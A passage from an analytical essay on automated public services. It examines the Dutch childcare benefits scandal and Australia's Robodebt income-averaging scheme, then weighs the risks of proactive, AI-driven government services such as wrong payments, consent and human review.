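Fewer abandoned calls may not mean better service either, because the agency may leave callers who give up on the virtual assistant out of the count, as the US Social Security Administration did. Sisto and colleagues mention better resolution times but give no figures. To tell whether callers were better off, one would need to know how many had to call again within a week and how many got the benefit they called about.

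The report's other main example at least has a named client, Queensland University of Technology in Australia. But the university only "expects" the most impressive results there, a 10% cut in response times and half as many follow-up requests. Consultants can't always publish a client's data, and the contact-centre story is believable, but it is weak evidence of what works because Accenture chose it from a large number of projects.

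### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two of the worst failures of automated government came from benefits agencies in rich countries with good records and working courts. In the Netherlands, parents applied for childcare benefit with an estimate of their income and childcare hours. The tax authority paid them in advance and settled the amount after the year ended. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials got no explanation for the high scores.

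The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that for part of that time the model used whether someone had Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk. In 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

The model influenced whom officials checked, but much of the damage came from the officials' later decisions. They applied the law as all-or-nothing. Parents who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove they had paid the last €200 of their own share of the costs could have to repay the full €10,000. Officials also classed many parents as acting deliberately or with gross negligence, which denied them an affordable repayment plan. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

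Some of the harm didn't involve the model. In 2014 the tax authority suspected one childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of families who used it. In 2017 the National Ombudsman sharply criticised the treatment of 232 of these families, but most of them waited years longer for redress.

A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and the tax authority, but also parliament for passing a law that made no allowance for hardship, and the administrative courts for upholding the harsh interpretation of it for years. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The next coalition planned to pay childcare providers directly, so that parents would no longer receive an advance they might have to repay. This would also be a redesign of the service, and it would address the problem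 better than a more accurate risk model.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for calculating welfare debts, used simple arithmetic rather than AI. From 2015 to 2019, the department that is now Services Australia compared the earnings people had reported every fortnight while on benefits with their yearly income in tax records. Previously, if the two didn't match, an official would usually investigate and could ask the employer for pay records. Robodebt removed most of that work. The department instead wrote to people, often years later, and asked them to explain the difference online. If they didn't answer or no longer had their payslips, the software spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt.

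Suppose a student received benefits for the first half of a year while earning nothing, then left benefits and earned $2,000 a fortnight for the second half, and reported everything correctly.

| Period | Real earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| 13 fortnights in work | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Averaging makes it look as if she hid $1,000 of earnings in every fortnight she was on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 (a simplified rule), she appears to have been overpaid by $425 each fortnight, or $5,525 in total, when she actually owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, but people who move on and off benefits seldom have them.

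In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law didn't allow debts based on averaging. The witnesses included mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

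Robodebt counts as a redesign in the sense used here. The department removed a step, and software started the cases and decided many of them. The department saved work by moving it to residents, who were much less able to do it than an official with the power to ask an employer for information. Before anyone follows Accenture's advice to reinvent services, someone must therefore ask whom each step protects, a condition that Accenture's slogans leave out.

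### Errors that reach people who never applied

The Dutch and Australian victims had applied for something and knew they were dealing with the agency. A proactive service also affects people who never applied. If it overlooks a family, the parents get no letter, so they have no decision to appeal and may not know the benefit exists. Under the old procedure, a wrongly rejected parent would at least have a rejection to show an adviser.

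A wrong payment can also do harm. Suppose the register still lists a child at an address in Vienna after the family has moved to Berlin, and the allowance keeps arriving. The parents never signed a form that explained the conditions, and may believe the money is theirs. Three years later, they owe about €7,000 at the 2016 rate. Estonia's agency has cancelled child benefits for nearly 3,000 children since 2019, mostly children living abroad, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. Those families may well have been in the wrong, but it is easier to make such mistakes in good faith when a service starts automatically.

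Automated errors also affect many people at once. Officials make different mistakes, and colleagues or supervisors catch some of them, but a wrong rule affects everyone in the same position. In a service that handles 80,000 births a year, a rule that fails for 1% of families fails for 800, who are likely to have something in common, such as a foreign birth certificate or parents with different surnames.

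Supporters of proactive services reply that consent, notice and human review can contain these risks. This is convincing for a payment like Austria's or Estonia's, because the amount is fixed by law, the registers are good, and the worst common error is a missing payment, which parents can still claim. Estonia asks for confirmation and keeps the ordinary application open. An agency could also investigate a few hundred births each year that led to no payment, which would identify families who don't know to complain.

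The two scandals show that the same safeguards can fail when the government is taking money away. Australia did send notices, but some went to old addresses, and the software could calculate a debt when someone didn't reply. The most important choice in a proactive service may be what happens when a person doesn't respond. In Austria, a parent with complete records gets paid without doing anything, while in Estonia the same parent would not be paid yet. Under Robodebt, people who didn't respond could end up owing thousands of dollars.

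Consent is weaker for a service that runs for years. Someone who switches on AutoGov in 2026 has agreed to the renewals they can foresee, but probably not to a fee that doubles in 2029. BCG found that most people are comfortable with AI acting on their behalf, but that general attitude is not permission for a particular payment. The agent could ask for consent again whenever the price or conditions change, though each request would make the government a little less "invisible".

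In the Netherlands, officials reviewed the flagged cases, but this safeguard failed because they couldn't see the reasons for the score and worked under a harsh reading of the law that the courts supported. A reviewer needs to see the facts the software used and have the power to overrule it, and the agency should collect no money until the review is over. The UAE's announcements differ on the role of humans. In April the prime minister spoke of AI that acts "without human intervention", while a later part of the programme has the motto "human leads, AI enables". *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems and human reviewers will continuously audit a control centre for the agents. Auditing the whole system is useful, but a resident with a wrong tax assessment needs a person who can change it.

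Successful appeals do not correct a faulty system if the agency treats each one as an exception. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of Australia's appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that income averaging did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the method, so the rulings helped only the people who had appealed, and the software kept issuing debt notices to others for more than two years.
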